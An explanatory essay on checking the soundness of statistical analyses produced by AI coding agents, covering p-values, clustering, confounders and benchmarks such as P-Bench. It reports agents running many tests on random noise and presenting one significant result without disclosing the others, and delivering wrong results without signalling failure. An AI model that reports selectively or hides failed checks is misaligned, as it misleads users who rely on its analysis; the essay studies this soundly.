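# How to judge whether AI-generated statistical analysis is sound

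## What must be right for a statistical analysis to be sound?

A statistical analysis uses data about some cases to answer a question that extends beyond them, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure or whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The analysis is sound if its conclusion follows from the data by steps that suit the question and how the data were produced. A sound analysis can still reach a false conclusion because of an unlucky sample, and an unsound one can be right by chance. A reader who doesn't already know the answer therefore has to judge the analysis by its steps.

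Until recently, people carried out nearly all of those steps themselves. Now an agent can do so. An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it and uses the output to choose the next step. The user supplies a dataset and a question in ordinary words, and minutes later has estimates, charts and a written conclusion.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81 percent had tried AI in their research and 20 percent used coding agents regularly, meaning more than once a week. Regular use was 39 percent among economists, 25 percent among political scientists and 6 percent in public health. These figures are probably too high, because Anthropic makes Claude Code, the most popular coding agent, and recruited respondents for a study that offered access to it, which attracts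 people already curious about AI. Regular use had risen to 40 percent by October, according to a follow-up, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). The follow-up also reports a randomized trial of free access to Claude Code. After six months, researchers with access had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

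### From a question to a conclusion

In an invented example, a school wants to know whether after-school tutoring raises maths scores. Two hundred pupils apply, the school gives places to 100 of them by lottery, and in June all 200 sit the same test. The pupils with places average 73 points and the others 70.

Someone first has to turn the question into an estimand, the exact quantity that the analysis is meant to estimate. "Does tutoring work?" allows more than one. Suppose that only 60 of the 100 lottery winners ever attended. The average effect of offering a place, among pupils who applied, is then about 3 points. If the offer did nothing for the 40 who stayed away, that average comes entirely from the 60 who attended, and the effect of attending is 3/0.6, or 5 points. Each number is the correct answer to a different question. A user who types only "does tutoring work?" leaves the agent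 to choose between them, and may never learn that there was a choice.

Next, the agent opens the data files, infers what each column means, joins tables, drops rows and decides how to handle missing values. Small decisions can change the answer substantially. If the school's file uses −99 to mean "absent" and the agent treats a single −99 as a score, the average for that student's group falls by about 1.7 points, more than half the size of the effect under study. In forecasting work, the agent must also notice look-ahead leakage, where a column contains information that nobody had yet at the time of the forecast.

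Then the agent chooses a specification, which is one complete set of analysis choices covering the outcome, sample, control variables, statistical model and method of inference. For the school, the simplest specification compares two averages. Others might adjust for last year's scores, leave out pupils who joined mid-year, or use the share who passed instead of the average mark. Each is defensible and gives a slightly different number. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky points out in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (2026) that in 2022 a researcher had to know some statistical software to get this far. With Claude Code, the user doesn't need to know the programming language, which package fits the model or how to specify it.

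The test and the written conclusion follow the specification, and the whole analysis can take a lot of code. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, examined several archives of published political science and found that a typical project has between 500 and 2,500 lines. Rainey argues that the decisions in the code should be reasonable, that the code should actually carry them out, and that an outsider should be able to check easily that it does. An agent's user can check all three only by opening the trace, the full record of the run with its code, outputs, discarded attempts and stated reasoning, because the finished report contains just a small part of it.

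### What the test can establish

The 3-point gap between the two groups of pupils might be luck. Suppose scores in each group have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 10 points. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far it would stray from the truth by chance in the lottery, is √(10²/100 + 10²/100), or about 1.414 points. The observed gap is 3/1.414 = 2.12 standard errors. If tutoring did nothing, a gap at least that large in either direction would have probability 0.034.

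The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect and the model's assumptions held. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, emphasize the assumptions. Here, the calculation assumes that the lottery was fair, that pupils did not drop out of the test for reasons connected with their scores, and that nobody chose this comparison because its p-value was small. A low p-value suggests that at least one assumption is wrong, which may be the assumption that tutoring does nothing or one of the others.

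So a p-value of 0.034 does not mean there is a 3.4 percent chance that tutoring is useless, nor a 3.4 percent chance that luck alone produced the gap. The calculation assumes that tutoring is useless, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. A p-value also does not measure how large or important an effect is, as Wasserstein and Lazar warned on behalf of the American Statistical Association in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016). In a trial with a million pupils, a gap of one twentieth of a point would give a p-value near 0.01.

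A confidence interval is more useful for judging size. Here the 95 percent interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.41, or 0.2 to 5.8 points. Effect sizes in this range fit the data reasonably well, given the model, and they run from almost no improvement to a large one. The 95 percent describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true effect or does not. If many studies with valid models each computed such an interval, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect.

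Researchers often call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. This rule can lead to two kinds of error. A false positive is a reported effect where none exists, and a valid test produces one in 5 percent of the cases where there is no effect. A false negative is a real effect that the test misses. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, and it is much higher for larger effects. With 200 pupils, the school's trial has a power of about 81 percent if tutoring truly adds 4 points, 56 percent if it adds 3, and 29 percent if it adds 2.

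Even when every analysis is faultless, a large share of significant findings can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and all 1,000 are tested with 80 percent power. The tests detect 80 of the true hypotheses, but they also produce significant results for 5 percent of the 900 false ones, or 45. Of the 125 significant findings, 36 percent are therefore wrong. This problem matters more now that agents make it easy to test 1,000 hypotheses.

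### Four kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is a coding error. Suppose the agent joins the school's test scores to a class list in which every pupil appears twice. The averages stay at 73 and 70, so nothing looks odd. But the software now counts 400 pupils, the standard error shrinks to 1.0, and the p-value drops from 0.034 to 0.003. *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) describes similar mistakes in Stata, a statistics program. One command merges files even when the identifiers are not unique, and may match the wrong records. Another deletes duplicate identifiers by keeping whichever record comes first. Neither triggers an error message. People were making such mistakes long before agents. The paper cites an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political-science journals that found substantive coding errors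 in 26, even though 85 percent of the articles were computationally reproducible.

Code can be free of bugs and still fit a model that does not suit the data. This is called misspecification when the mismatch between what the model assumes and how the data arose is large enough to distort the estimate or its uncertainty. Suppose the lottery had drawn ten whole classes of 20 pupils each. Classmates share a teacher, so their scores resemble one another, and 200 such pupils carry less information than 200 unconnected ones. With a correlation of 0.1 between classmates, the variance of the gap is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as the simple formula gives. The standard error rises to 2.4 points and the p-value to more than 0.2. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives a case from cancer genetics. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, whether the number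 of mutations in a tumour is associated with the tumour's purity. GPT-5.4 noted that the data contained a few extreme points but still fitted a straight line, which such points can tilt, and reported a highly significant association. A test based on ranks, which reduces the influence of outliers, finds no significant association.

A specification can also suit its data well and still mislead, if the analyst picked it from many for its result. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted answer, without saying so, is called p-hacking. The same bias can arise unintentionally through the many defensible choices an analyst could have made, which statisticians call forking paths. *The era of the statisticAIn?* describes how the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gave Claude Code a dataset of 100 people that was pure random noise and asked for interesting patterns. The agent reported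 that more educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. It had run about 25 tests. In 25 independent tests on pure noise, the chance that at least one is significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72 percent. When Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, the agent multiplied its p-value by 25, got 0.475 and withdrew the finding. It could make this correction, but did so only after someone who already suspected the answer asked. Reading the code for the reported test would not have revealed the problem, which was that the agent had run about 24 others. Wasserstein and Lazar hold that no valid conclusion can rest on a p-value unless the reader knows at least how many analyses were run, which ones, and how the analyst chose among them.

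Last, the report's conclusions can go further than the results. In the school's case, "Tutoring raises pupils' scores by 3 points" is too strong, because the trial estimated the effect of offering tutoring, and only among pupils keen enough to apply. Another common mistake is to report "no effect" because a result isn't statistically significant. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both observe a difference of exactly 3, one with a standard error of 2 (p = 0.13) and the other with a standard error of 1 (p = 0.003). A careless analyst would say that one trial found an effect, the other found none and the evidence conflicts, even though the two estimates are identical.

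### Why running code and fluent prose are weak evidence

A feature of an analysis is evidence of soundness only if sound analyses have it more often than unsound ones. Code that runs without errors is weak evidence by this standard, because an agent runs its script, reads any error message and tries again. This process is very good at removing mistakes that produce error messages, but it gives the agent much less information about other mistakes.

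In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six major models 40 tasks in three programming languages, first as chatbots that only write a script and then as agents that can run and revise it. Success rose from 84 to 97 percent, so the agents are usually right on well-defined coding tasks. They eliminated almost all failures in which the script crashes or returns incomplete results, but only about half of the silent failures, in which it runs and returns a wrong value. If most of the agents' remaining failures are silent, then silent failures made up roughly a third of the chatbots' failures. Because few of the agents' scripts crash, users can rely less on crashes to warn them that something is wrong.

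Harder tasks leave more room for silent error. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to run DS-STAR, an agent that checks its own work in rounds, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those runs it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. About 42 percent of all the substantive answers it delivered were wrong in this way. In one task, the agent had to set two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows matched, which produced a tidy 25-row table pairing every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other. Stronger models should do better than this one, but a user who received such a table from them would have no more warning that it was wrong.

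The same holds when two models differ greatly in quality. *Agentic coding without the cloud (2026)* compared how well models small enough to run on a researcher's own machine prepared survey data. In a follow-up check, data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same regression coefficients as the correct dataset. Scripts from the worst, Ministral 3 14B, also ran without warnings and produced variables that looked well formed. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the errors, and a user with a new question has no correct data to compare with.

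Good prose is even weaker evidence that an analysis is sound, because a language model writes as smoothly about a chance result as about a real one. When Kucharski opened a new session on the same random numbers, Claude reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. It suggested that men and women might spend their free time differently, or that men might undercount their activities, and said the result would be useful to anyone designing leisure services.

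Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) write in *Verifying the Verifiers* that AI can now produce evaluations of public policy, from start to finish, "that look like real papers". They used an AI checker on 1,000 such papers from their own project. The checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, according to a passage from *The Economist* quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026). Some of the severe errors invalidated the headline result. In a separate check of 100 papers from the top five economics journals, AI models found a grave error in about one in ten, with a human reviewing the serious errors. The two procedures differed too much for a direct comparison, and both counts depend on the accuracy of the checkers.

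## Did the agent choose a model and a test that suit the data?

Every statistical model makes assumptions about how the data arose, for example that the observations are independent or that a relationship follows a straight line. Software fits the model and prints a p-value whether or not those assumptions hold, so an agent that picks the wrong model gets no error message. Someone has to compare the model with the data and how people collected them to find the mistake. Statisticians have long known the common mismatches, most of which leave signs in the output.

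### A worked example with classrooms

Suppose an education authority tests a reading programme in 40 classrooms of 25 pupils each. It picks 20 classrooms at random to use the programme, and the other 20 continue as before. At the end of the year, the 500 pupils in the programme score 1.58 points higher on average than the other 500, on a test with a standard deviation of 10. An agent compares the two groups with an ordinary t-test, which gives a standard error of √(10²/500 + 10²/500), or 0.632 points. The difference is 2.5 standard errors, the p-value is about 0.01, and the agent reports that the programme works.

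The t-test assumes that the 1,000 pupils' scores are independent, but classmates' scores resemble one another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between classrooms. Suppose ρ is 0.1.

To see what this does to the standard error, take one classroom of m pupils whose scores each have variance σ². If the scores were independent, their total would have variance mσ². But each of the m pupils has m − 1 classmates, and each of these pairings adds a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the total is therefore mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Because the authority assigned whole classrooms, the same factor multiplies the variance of the estimated effect. Here the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4.

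The standard error grows by a factor of √3.4, or 1.84, to 1.17 points. The gap is now 2.5/1.84 = 1.36 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.17. The estimate is still 1.58 points, but its 95 percent interval widens from (0.3, 2.8) to (−0.7, 3.9). If the programme had no effect, the agent's t-test would give a significant result about 29 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

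In this trial, 1,000 pupils carry as much information as 1,000/3.4 = 294 independent ones. Bigger classes would not help much, because 40 classrooms with a correlation of 0.1 can never carry more information than 40/0.1 = 400 independent pupils. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises that the number of groups usually matters more than their size, and gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical range of correlations in its field. Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when groups are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that it multiplies the standard error by 3.31 when each group has 1,000 members.

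The simplest check is to average each classroom and compare 20 averages with 20 others. Another is to use cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. Researchers routinely use them with data from schools, villages or firms, according to *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026), so an agent that omits them departs from ordinary practice.

The right correction depends on how the authority assigned the programme. If it had randomly chosen half the pupils in each classroom for the programme, differences between classrooms would mostly cancel out of the comparison, and the correct standard error would be about 5 percent smaller than the t-test's. *Design effect in multicenter studies* describes how clustering reduces power when whole groups receive a treatment but increases it when individuals within each group do. An agent that applied the formula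 above to every dataset with a "classroom" column would therefore get some standard errors wrong.

Sometimes the dataset has no column for the group each person belongs to. *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use* surveyed students at ten institutions in Pakistan without recording who attended which. The researchers had to recompute every interval under assumed correlations of 0.01 and 0.02 between students at the same institution, which made the standard errors 16 and 31 percent larger, respectively. An agent could do the same only if somebody told it that the students came from ten institutions.

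Large datasets make the problem worse because they can produce extremely small p-values. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) studied how long 32.5 million lines of code from 120 software projects survived. Nine of fifteen effects looked significant only when the analysis treated the lines as independent, which they were not, because programmers add and delete lines together. Grouping the lines by project made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times wider and raised one p-value from below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.22. Gurov now regards p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as a warning sign.

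### Outliers, spread, outcomes and gaps

An outlier does the most damage when it has high leverage, meaning it lies far from the other points on the explanatory variable. Suppose 49 tumours average 5 mutations with a standard deviation of 3, and a fiftieth has 100. In a straight-line regression of some outcome on the number of mutations, the fiftieth tumour has a leverage of 0.95. If its outcome changed, the fitted line at that point would move 95 percent as far, so this one tumour almost determines the slope. A rank-based test, such as Spearman's correlation, replaces the 100 with its rank, 50, which removes most of the tumour's influence.

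The classic t-test assumes that both groups have the same spread, but violating this assumption causes serious errors only in some designs. With 100 people in each group, the test gives the right standard error even if one group's standard deviation is 20 and the other's is 10. With 20 people in the more variable group and 180 in the other, it gives a standard error of 2.7 when the correct figure is 4.5, and about one test in four is then a false positive. Welch's version avoids this by estimating each group's spread separately.

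The model also has to suit the kind of outcome. A straight line fitted to yes-or-no outcomes can predict probabilities above 1, though economists often accept this when they only want an average effect. Times until an event are harder to model, because a study usually ends before the event has happened to everyone. A regression on completed lifetimes leaves out the unfinished cases, which statisticians call censored. In Gurov's data, that would discard three quarters of the lines and keep only those already removed.

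The Cox model is the usual tool for censored data. It estimates a hazard ratio, the factor by which a treatment multiplies the rate of the event, and assumes that this factor stays constant over time. Suppose an operation doubles the death rate in the first months and halves it afterwards. The single hazard ratio might be near 1 and hide both effects.

Missing data can bias even a randomized trial. In the tutoring trial described earlier, 100 pupils with places averaged 73 points and 100 without averaged 70. If ten pupils without places, who would have averaged 50, skip the test, the other 90 average 72.2 and the apparent effect drops from 3 points to 0.8. An agent that deletes incomplete rows, the default in much statistical software, will report the smaller number. Filling in missing values can also introduce errors. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Ministral 3 14B prepared survey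 data collected in several waves. It filled in missing values before combining the waves and didn't follow their order, so it recorded some participants' sex incorrectly.

### Which variables belong in the model?

A confounder is a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the analysis leaves it out, the estimated effect of the treatment includes the confounder's influence. A similar problem arises when one variable stands in for another. In an early version of Gurov's model, a greater variety of characters in a line of code appeared to make the line less likely to be deleted, with a p-value below 10⁻¹³⁰. An outside reader suggested that variety was only a stand-in for length, since longer lines have room for more different characters. Once Gurov added length to the model, what remained of the variety measure had no effect.

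Adjusting for every available variable isn't safe either, because some variables lie on the path from the treatment to the outcome. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a team of agents, running mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that tests hypotheses about medical images. One hypothesis was that brain tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene have larger enhancing regions, which are the parts that light up on a scan after contrast dye is injected. A direct comparison gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸. In four of five runs, the agents adjusted for tumour grade, obtained a p-value of 0.593 and concluded that there was no significant association; the fifth run stopped on a formatting check. Tumours without the mutation are mostly grade IV, and grade IV tumours enhance the most, so adjusting for grade removed the difference that the agents were supposed to measure.

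Instrumental variables can be used to estimate an effect when people choose their own treatment. The tutoring lottery is an instrument for attendance, and the earlier estimate that attending raised scores by 3/0.6 = 5 points was an instrumental-variable estimate. It requires that the lottery was random, that winning changed attendance, and that winning affected scores only through attendance. If the winners who stayed away still gained a point each, perhaps from encouragement at home, the true effect of attending would be (3 − 0.4)/0.6 = 4.3 points. An analyst could not detect this from the lottery results, but could detect a weak instrument. If only 5 percent of winners had attended, the same 3-point gap would imply an absurd effect of 60 points, with a standard error of 28.

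The table gives a symptom and a check for each error.

| Error | What a reader might notice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored clustering | Treatment varies by group, but the analysis counts individuals | Compare group averages, or use cluster-robust standard errors |
| High-leverage outliers | A few points lie far from the rest | Refit without them, or run a rank-based test |
| Unequal variance | Groups differ in both size and spread | Use Welch's test or robust standard errors |
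| Wrong outcome type | Impossible predictions, or unfinished cases missing from the sample | Compare the model with the values the outcome can take |
| Non-proportional hazards | Survival curves cross | Estimate the hazard ratio separately for early and late periods |
| Mishandled missing data | The sample shrinks between steps, or codes such as −99 appear as values | Compare the missing share across groups, and try other assumptions |
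| Omitted confounder | Groups already differed before the treatment | Add the variable, or calculate how strong a hidden one would have to be |
| Control affected by the treatment | A large effect vanishes after adjustment | Find out whether the treatment could have changed the control, and refit without it |
| Bad instrument | A huge estimate with a huge standard error | Test how strongly the instrument predicts treatment, and argue the rest from outside knowledge |

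A confounder and a variable affected by the treatment can look the same in the output, because adding either one to the model can change the estimate. The analyst should control for the confounder but leave out the variable affected by the treatment. Telling them apart requires knowing what causes what, which is why *VERITAS* suggests that agents draw a causal diagram before they select controls.

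*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions about real datasets, mostly from published political science. The model named the right general strategy, such as an instrumental variable, in 81 percent of cases but got every part of the specification right in only 38 percent. It left out necessary controls in 42 cases and included harmful ones in 10. In one study of men's attitudes, the intended instrument was whether a man's next-younger sibling was a sister. GPT-5.3 missed it and treated the data as an ordinary observational study.

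The 38 percent probably makes GPT-5.3 look worse than it was. In 28 of the failures, GPT-5.3 called the effect at an eligibility cutoff a "local average treatment effect", as many economists do, but the answer key had "conditional average treatment effect". Another 24 failures are closer to a single mistake, because they all came from variants of one textbook example in which GPT-5.3 took an observational dataset for a randomized trial. Over the whole benchmark, 83 percent of the estimates fell within the reference analysis's confidence interval.

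A wrong adjustment can also produce enormous errors. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 scripts for estimating known effects. Two of the scripts missed by more than 100 billion standard deviations, an error large enough that a user would notice it. The causes of the most extreme errors included weighting the sample incorrectly and ignoring instructions about the shape of the relationships.

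### P-Bench

Miao and colleagues built P-Bench to test whether agents choose suitable methods without a hint. It has 425 tasks, each with a scientific question, a dataset and a description of the variables. The agent chooses a method, runs it in the statistics language R, reports a p-value and decides whether to reject the hypothesis of no effect. The tasks come from economics papers, cancer-genomics papers and biostatistics teaching materials from Vanderbilt University. They cover 17 kinds of method, and no kind accounts for more than 19 percent of the tasks, so an agent can't succeed by always running the same test.

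An AI pipeline based on Claude Code made the answer keys by extracting statistical claims from the sources and rerunning the analyses behind them. For economics it ran the researchers' replication scripts, and for biology it rebuilt the analysis from the methods section. It kept a claim only if the rerun led to the same decision as the source, and it used the rerun's p-value instead of the one in the text. Reviewers trained in statistics then audited every task. The team also added realistic defects to some datasets. The 222 "hard" tasks either contain such a defect or need a method with demanding assumptions, such as Cox regression or instrumental variables, and the other 203 are "easy".

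P-Bench reports two scores, Raw and Strict. Raw is the share of runs in which the agent's decision matches the key at the 0.05 level. Strict also requires the agent's p-value to be close to the key's. P-Bench converts both p-values to z-scores, the number of standard errors that would produce each one in a two-sided test, and the z-scores must differ by less than 0.5. If the key is 0.03, for example, Strict accepts p-values from about 0.008 to 0.05. The table shows average percentages for single runs. Fisher-R1 is an agent that the P-Bench team trained from Qwen-2.5-Coder, a small open model.

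| Language model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 82.8 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

GPT-5.4 did well on the easy tasks. On the hard ones it reached the correct decision in 58.3 percent of runs, but random guessing would be right about half the time because the decision has only two possible values. In nearly half of the hard runs where it decided correctly, its p-value was not close to the one in the answer key. Doubling the permitted difference to 1 raises its hard Strict score only from 30.5 to 38.4 percent. Newer models may do better.

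These tasks include the tumour-purity case from the previous section, in which GPT-5.4 noted the outliers but still fitted a straight line. Fisher-R1 used Spearman's correlation on the same data and correctly found no significant association. A user who skimmed GPT-5.4's trace would have seen a sensible remark about outliers and might have assumed the analysis dealt with them. Checking the line of code that fits the model is safer.

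To analyze failures, the team compared one run per task from the smaller Fisher-R1-7B with one from the model it started from. Training raised the number of Strict successes from 124 to 212, mostly by cutting the runs that failed to finish properly from 185 to 36. Of the 213 tasks that Fisher-R1-7B still got wrong, 78 involved a badly specified model or design, including 29 with the wrong method, and 65 involved defects in the data. It succeeded on 57 percent of clean tasks but only 23 percent of those with added defects. The team found no case where the arithmetic alone was at fault. Whenever the sample, model and type of standard error were right, the p-value was too. So a reviewer of this kind of agent gains little by recomputing its numbers and should spend the time checking those choices.

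Fisher-R1 was trained on simulated datasets with known answers. It first learned to imitate worked solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to explore the data and check assumptions before selecting a test. It then learned by trial and error, with a reward that depended mostly on how close its p-value was to the correct one. With only 14 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, so training can reduce the weakness, but it still failed the Strict criterion on two thirds of those tasks.

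### Is one answer key fair?

P-Bench compares each run with a single p-value, yet many questions allow more than one sound method. One of Fisher-R1's training tasks is to determine whether two groups of servers differ in response time. The answer key uses the rank-based Mann–Whitney test, which gives a p-value of 0.018, and labels Welch's t-test, which gives 0.071, "naive". But Mann–Whitney checks whether one group tends to be slower, while Welch's test checks whether the average times differ. Someone who pays for total server time cares about the average and could reasonably prefer Welch's test.

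Miao and colleagues acknowledge that several procedures may be defensible for the same task, so they don't base the training reward or the scores on the name of the method. An agent may use any test, and they argue that an inappropriate one will typically give a p-value far from the reference. They add that the reference analyses come from peer-reviewed papers or authoritative course materials and that experts audited them.

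The reply works when all the defensible methods give similar p-values. When they don't, as with the servers, an agent can make a reasonable choice and still fail. Strict also penalizes some differences that hardly matter. A p-value of 0.5 fails against a key of 0.9, though neither is evidence of an effect, and 0.00001 fails against 0.0001, though both are strong evidence. But an unsuitable method can also pass by luck if its p-value lands near the right one. On balance, the Strict scores probably understate how often the agents' analyses were defensible. The low Raw scores on the hard tasks are harder to explain away, because a run fails Raw only if its decision is the opposite of the reference or it gives no readable answer.

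Sawarni and colleagues allow more room for judgement in the choice of controls, accepting any set that includes the necessary variables and avoids the harmful ones. But they too have only one reference specification per question, which they list as a limitation. Measuring how far valid specifications disagree in practice requires many analyses of the same data.

### A clinical study, stage by stage

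P-Bench scores only the end of an analysis, whereas *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) judges five stages: the research questions, the plan, the data preparation, the statistical analysis and the written interpretation. The researchers used public data on 7,802 patients treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for macular degeneration, an eye disease, and the R script from a published study of the same data. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 27 times between February and July 2026. In nine runs the agent only had to propose research questions. In another nine it received three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the other nine it received a finished plan. Each group of nine had three runs in a chat window, three with a coding agent and three with a more autonomous desktop agent.

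The first two stages went well. Two graders gave the proposed questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, though only 3.0 for novelty. All nine plans used the right family of methods. But a good plan didn't guarantee good code, and the two best plans led to some of the worst analyses.

Errors began with patient selection. In all six chat and coding-agent runs where the AI wrote its own plan, it analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of the reference's 5,978, because its code excluded cases exactly on a boundary. Rerunning the analysis would not have exposed this mistake, since it occurred in every repetition. In separate sessions, Claude could recall the published figure of 5,978.

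When the researchers supplied a plan, the agent usually got the patient count right but made another error. The plan told it to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model and explained why, but all eight runs that finished included it. In four of them, the hazard ratio for initial eyesight fell from the reference value of 1.43 to between 1.22 and 1.26. In the other four, it hardly changed. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce what a plan describes more reliably than they omit what it tells them to leave out. They advise reviewers to compare the model formula in the code with the plan, line by line.

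Some differences from the reference were not errors. Several runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 where the reference had 1.434. The runs calculated the ratio per letter of eyesight on the chart, and the reference calculated it per five letters. The results are almost the same, since 1.075⁵ is 1.436.

In the last stage, 8 of 17 written summaries were satisfactory on every criterion and two contained clinically meaningful errors. One of these two reported an effect in the wrong direction because the code was faulty. The agent wrote that patients with better initial eyesight "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time, and did not check the code.

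None of the 18 runs that were supposed to fit models tested whether hazards were proportional, and only one mentioned the assumption. When the researchers tested the reference model, several important variables violated the assumption. They also found that the published script, like the agents, had ignored clustering by patient, so an agent that handled clustering correctly would have departed from the reference.

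The researchers then asked explicitly for diagnostics, and Claude ran them in 17 of 18 runs, so it could evidently do these checks but had not done them unprompted. The study was small and tested one language model on one dataset that people had already cleaned, so the error rates may not carry over to other work. Wu and colleagues recommend writing the diagnostics into the analysis plan, along with what the agent should do if an assumption fails.

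## Can an agent's analyses be tested against known answers?

P-Bench and the eye study compared agents' work with earlier analyses, which can contain mistakes. To measure how often an agent is right, a tester needs a correct answer key. The three main ways to get one are simulating the data, planting a pattern in real data, and rerunning a published study.

### Where a known answer can come from

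A simulation gives the most certain answer key, because the tester writes the process that produces the data. For the reading programme in the previous section, with 40 classrooms of 25 pupils and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates, a simulation could add exactly 2 points to the score of every pupil in the programme. Even a perfect analysis of one dataset will usually miss 2 by a point or so, so the tester generates several hundred datasets and checks whether the estimates average 2 and whether about 95 percent of the 95 percent intervals contain 2. An agent that always ran the ordinary t-test would pass the first check but fail the second, since only about 71 percent of its intervals would contain 2.

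Running an agent hundreds of times is expensive. It is cheaper to run the script it wrote for one dataset on all the others, but this tests only the script, and the agent might have chosen a different method for another dataset.

Simulated data contain only the complications that the tester thought to include, so a tester can instead plant a pattern in a real table, which keeps the table's own oddities. For example, the tester might raise the bicycle rental counts on days when the temperature is near 20 degrees, then ask the agent which variable shows a peak in rentals and at what value. The tester knows the right answer only for the planted pattern, so they must check that no pattern already in the table could also answer the question.

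A published study provides a realistic question, real data and an expert's answer. But if the answer key is what the researchers reported, it includes any mistakes they made, and an agent that repeats those mistakes is marked correct.

### Patterns planted in real tables

In *SLEUTHBENCH*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in six public tables of 1,000 rows each, on subjects such as house prices and road traffic. For each pattern, one program edits the table and another measures the result. If the pattern is a peak, the second program sorts the rows by the relevant variable into five equal groups. It accepts the table only if the average outcome clearly rises and then falls across the groups, and the group with the highest average contains the planted peak. Jia and colleagues asked about each of the 70 accepted cases twice, once in technical language and once in the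 language of a business user.

Half of the benchmark's tasks are about data quality, such as finding a label that really means "missing". The other half are about how variables, or features, affect an outcome, such as finding two that matter only in combination. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from six models that could run Python. For the last column, the models also had precomputed statistics.

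| Model | Data quality | Feature effects | Feature effects, with precomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5 | 51.6 | 82.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5 | 45.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9 | 34.4 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2 | 29.7 | 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6 | 18.8 | 53.1 |
| All six | 83.8 | 41.9 | 68.0 |

With Python alone, the models answered 64.6 percent of all questions correctly. They were much better at finding faults in a table than at working out how its variables affect the outcome, which requires choosing which variables to examine and how. For example, the planted pattern in a traffic table involved month and temperature, but Luna chose month and weather description. Those two columns have 12 and 28 possible values, which makes 336 combinations for 1,000 rows, or about three rows per combination. With so few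 rows in each, traffic will differ a lot between combinations by chance, and Jia and colleagues suggest that Luna's measure of association reflected these chance differences rather than a real pattern.

The precomputed statistics, which included fitted curves for single variables and pairs of variables, raised accuracy on feature effects from 41.9 to 68.0 percent, so the models could often recognize patterns they had failed to find. That is encouraging because an organisation can compute such statistics automatically. But the gain may be smaller in ordinary work, since fitted curves are well suited to finding the kinds of pattern planted in the benchmark.

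Flaws in the questions probably explain some of the failures. On feature effects, accuracy with Python alone was 51.0 percent for technical questions and 32.8 percent for business ones. In three of the nine business templates, the agent is asked only which pairs of features "behave unexpectedly when considered together", and a real table could have several reasonable answers. The technical questions, by contrast, usually state that a certain kind of pattern exists, so they don't test whether an agent would notice it unprompted.

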